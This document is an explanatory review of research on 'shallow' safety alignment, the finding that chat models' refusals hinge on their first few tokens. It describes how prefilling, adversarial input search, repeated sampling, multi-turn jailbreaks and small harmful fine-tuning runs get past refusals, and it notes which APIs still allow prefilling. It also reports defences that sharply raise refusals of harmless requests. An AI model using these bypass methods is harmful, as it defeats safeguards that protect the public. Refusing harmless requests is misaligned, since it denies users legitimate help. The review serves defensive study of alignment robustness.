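When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it usually does so in the first few words of its reply, and the rest of the reply follows from those words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test on the same Llama model in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

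Qi and colleagues then supplied refusal openings to base models, which have no safety training, and let them continue. The percentages of harmful replies were:

| Supplied opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. Supplying a five-word opening therefore made a base model about as safe as its chat version. In ordinary text, a refusal often follows an apology, so a base model has already learned to continue an apology with a refusal, much as a model tends to continue its own earlier mistakes. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

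### Comparing a chat model with its base model

To find out whether safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with which Dongre and colleagues measured drift:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P(w) is the probability the chat model gives the next token w, Q(w) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives them 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.30 and 0.70, the divergence is about 1.09. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.50 in one model and 0.55 and 0.45 in the other, the divergence is 0.005.

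Qi and colleagues gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful instructions with complete harmful answers, then measured how much the models' predictions diverged at each token of the answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them, so once a harmful answer is a few words long, the chat model predicts the next word much as its base model does. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

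### Why safety training stops at the opening

If the first token of an answer is very unlikely, the whole answer is too. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and then completes it with probability 0.9. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the complete answer with a probability of only 0.00009. But whenever the first token is already in place, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.9.

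The usual training methods do little to change a model's behaviour beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Example replies written by people don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores for its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, few bad openings remain to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts its next words well, so training has less to correct. If the model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, they prove that

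‖gradient of the next-token probabilities‖ < C √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's scores. With ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.2 C.

Measured probabilities are much lower than the theorem assumes. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability rose steeply over the first few tokens of a refusal and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, so the theorem does not guarantee any reduction. Lyu and colleagues treat their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. That version can explain why early tokens receive more of the training signal, but not why later ones change so little.

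### What happens after a compliant opening

Prefilling lets a caller replace the model's first words and so skip the point where a shallow refusal would occur. Qi and colleagues measured the effect by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, later ran a similar test on a newer model. The percentages of harmful replies were:

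| Harmful tokens supplied | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | |
| 10 | 51.5 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 78.8 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 68.5 |

Most of the increase in Llama 2's harmful replies came from the first five tokens, and another 35 added only 15 percentage points. Even with all 40 tokens supplied, 43% of its replies were not harmful, so safety training has some effect beyond the opening. In Llama 3, harmful replies became less common as the supplied text grew longer.

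Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, supplied the first six tokens of the reply to nine other open models and had a separate model judge the results. On one benchmark, the share of replies judged harmful varied widely, from 17.7% for Llama 2 13B to 95.4% for Mistral 7B. The rate depends heavily on how harm is judged. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22.9% with the model as judge, but 73.1% when any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as harmful.

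Shallow alignment also helps explain other jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Some attackers search for an input that makes a compliant opening more likely. Others randomly sample many replies, since one may happen to open without a refusal.

### Fine-tuning and the first tokens

Some companies let customers fine-tune a chat model, which means training it further on their own examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the largest losses and gradients, and their probabilities changed the most. This suggests that a few steps were enough because they only had to undo the refusal at the start.

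If that is right, limiting changes to the first tokens should preserve most of the safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this with a new loss that multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2σ(β (ln p_before − ln p_now))

where p_before is the token's probability before fine-tuning, p_now is its current probability, σ is the sigmoid function and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start, w is 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely, w is 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The percentages of harmful replies from Llama 2 7B Chat were:

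| Fine-tuning data | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Limited fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples of total obedience | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Maths problems | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Standard fine-tuning weakened refusals even when the data was harmless. With the limit, the model still learned the harmless tasks, although its maths accuracy was 37.4% rather than 41.7%. The results are good evidence that much of the refusal behaviour depends on the first five tokens. But the method helps only when the provider runs the fine-tuning, because anyone who has the weights can use the standard loss.

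### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusals deeper. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came at the beginning. Otherwise, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. They mixed in ordinary requests, with answers from the original model, to preserve its other behaviour. The percentages of harmful replies were:

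| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Inputs found by automated search | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens, as intended. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training worked best against prefilling, the attack its examples imitate. The tests supplied at most 40 tokens, well within the range used in training. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals.

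Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Xue and colleagues added examples of replies that begin to comply and then switch to a refusal. On one benchmark, these lowered Vicuna 7B's rate of harmful replies from 92.5% to 15.2% when the start of its reply was supplied. Examples that refused from the first word didn't help, leaving the rate at 93.7%. On another benchmark, the rate was still about 68% with the examples that switched to a refusal. Those examples also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

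Training on bad openings doesn't cover replies that go wrong later. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage inside a refusal and found that the model could continue with harmful content, even after a long stretch of refusing. To counter this, they generated several such passages for each training example, picked the one most likely to make the model continue harmfully, and trained the model to return to its refusal. This method made models more resistant to inserted passages and was competitive with other defences against prefilling.

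*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, SEA, which revises the whole reply at once. The model first drafts a complete reply. SEA then repeatedly adjusts the scores of all the reply's tokens together, in the direction that improves the rating from a separate reward model, before turning the scores into text. A bad opening can therefore change after the rest of the reply has been drafted. Each reply requires repeated passes through both models.

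*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds safety reflection into pretraining instead and calls deep alignment an open challenge. The paper also cites evidence that safety behaviour depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons and that a single direction in the residual stream can control it. If so, refusals could remain fragile even if training covered every token of the reply.

### Judging the risk before replying

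Some defences rely on the strong influence of the first tokens. D-STT, which Gu and colleagues based on their count of refusal openings, forces every reply to begin with a token that typically opens the model's refusals. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this token is "I". The model then writes the rest freely, and because "I" can also begin a helpful answer, replies to harmless requests get only slightly worse. Gu and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces harmful output across eight kinds of jailbreak.

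SafeThinker assesses each request before the model replies. A small classifier uses the model's final internal vectors to sort requests into harmful, benign and uncertain. Harmful requests receive a fixed refusal. Benign ones go to a copy of the model that Fang and colleagues trained, using Qi and colleagues' method, to refuse even after a reply has begun harmfully. For uncertain requests, the original model and the copy choose each token together, and the copy takes over when their predictions differ too much.

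When Llama 3 8B's replies were prefilled with 20 harmful tokens, SafeThinker reduced the share of harmful replies from 78.8% to 5.5%. The trained copy alone reduced it to 0.6%. The classifier made the full system slightly worse against prefilling because it often misclassified prefilled requests as benign or uncertain. Against the other jailbreaks, the full system gave harmful replies at most 0.2% of the time, compared with up to 6.6% for the copy alone.

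### Safety in long conversations

A refusal learned in training is stored in the weights, so it can't lose its share of attention the way an instruction in the system prompt can. But the model's first words still depend on the whole context, which a long conversation can change greatly. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This was a developer's observation about its own product, and it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of what people say in long conversations.

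Multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, have the same ambiguity. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShallowDefend* that these attacks work because the conversation gradually makes a compliant opening the natural continuation. But the attacks hide the user's aim as well as adding text, so their success doesn't show that length alone weakens refusals. Making the same direct request after different amounts of neutral conversation would test the effect of length better.

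Ma and colleagues' defence has the model write down a decision before it answers. Each reply starts with a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by a line with the word "comply" or "refuse", and then the answer. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward of 1 if its decision in the last turn matched the known nature of the conversation and an answer followed, and 0 otherwise. The harmless training conversations were about as long as the harmful ones, so the model couldn't learn to refuse just because a conversation was long. The results before and after, in percent, were:

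| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five multi-turn benchmarks | 59.9 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 93.4 |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0 → 58.5 | 22.3 → 75.2 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest benchmark | 10.0 → 20.4 | 7.2 → 26.4 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSB benchmark | 30.0 → 54.4 | 15.6 → 56.8 |

Prompting the models to use the same format, without training, raised the average safety score only to 66.3% in Llama and 71.8% in Qwen. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled in Llama and more than tripled in Qwen, which many users would notice.

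In another version, a separate classifier graded the answers and the model could also choose to redirect the user. It raised Llama's score on attacks written by people to 71.1%. Removing the decision line from this version lowered safety on every benchmark, and the model did worse on those attacks than with no defence. Removing the assessment did less damage.

Ma and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and those of an untrained model that used the same format. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. They conclude that their method removes the single weak point that shallow alignment creates, but their other tests suggest that this overstates the result. Overwriting the decision could make replies safer or less safe, and a forced "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training. Training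 made the answers more resistant to a changed decision, but they still depended on a short span near the start of the output.

### Reasoning models and access to prefilling

Many current models reason before they reply, so their output doesn't begin with a refusal or an answer. This lets them consider a request first, but it doesn't show that their safety training is deep. A brief conclusion in the reasoning could determine the reply much as the decision line does in ShallowDefend. The experiments on shallow alignment used small open models, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and don't show whether alignment is still shallow in the strongest reasoning models. Outsiders can't repeat the token-by-token comparison on a closed model because it requires probabilities from both the chat model and its base version.

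Developers of closed models can, however, prevent callers from supplying the opening of a reply. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to enforce formats and keep characters consistent in role-play. The company has since withdrawn the feature from several models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, doesn't support prefilling, and Claude Fable 5 returns an error. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return one. Whatever the reason for the change, it blocks one kind of jailbreak but doesn't make the models' refusals less dependent on the first tokens of a reply.

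Other providers still allow prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta feature that makes a reply begin with the caller's text and also accepts text for the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud (2026) lets callers supply the opening of replies from models it hosts. People who run an open model on their own computers can always prefill its replies, which makes training against bad openings more important for open models.

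### Attention sinks and safety training

The context usually opens with a BOS token or a formatting marker, which acts as the attention sink, and the reply may start thousands of tokens later. Prefilling changes the start of the reply but not the first token of the context or, because of the causal mask, that token's internal vectors. Prefilling therefore can't turn a refusal into a harmful answer by changing the sink token. The supplied words and the model's tendency to continue them are enough to explain the harmful answer.

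The strength of the sink may still reveal something about how a model processes harmful text. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, use it to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning. They define the sink as the token that receives the most attention from other tokens, which is usually the first one in the context. A head's sink value, α, is the average attention that the other tokens give to it. They then compare two sets of texts, harmful requests with harmful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The sink divergence of head h is

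d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

A head that gives the sink 62% of its attention on harmful answers and 58% on refusals has a divergence of 0.04. About half the heads had a positive divergence and half a negative one. Models fine-tuned on data with more harmful examples became more harmful, and more of their heads had a positive divergence. In one case, the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to half. Liu and colleagues infer that heads with a positive divergence help a model learn harmful behaviour.

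Their method, Surgery, penalises positive divergence during fine-tuning:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of max(0, d_h) over all heads

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that Surgery improved defence by 5.90%, 11.25% and 9.55% on three safety benchmarks. Harmful scores were on average 9.38% lower than with the limit on early tokens from Qi and colleagues, and accuracy on the customer's task was similar. Like that limit, Surgery requires the provider to control the fine-tuning.

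The evidence that the sink itself matters is weaker. Small random differences alone would give about half of the heads a positive divergence, and an increase of 27 heads is modest. A head's average attention to the first token also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so a difference in length between harmful answers and refusals could produce a divergence. Liu and colleagues also switched off groups of heads and concluded that removing those with positive divergence makes a model less harmful, but they state the opposite in one sentence about the results.

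If attention to the sink means that a head is idle, Surgery trains heads to be at least as active on harmful answers as on refusals, which might help the model recognise harmful text. But the penalty also exposes the model to extra harmful answers and refusals at every training step, and this could improve safety even if the method measured attention to a different token. Applying the same penalty to attention on an ordinary token would show how much of the benefit depends on the sink.
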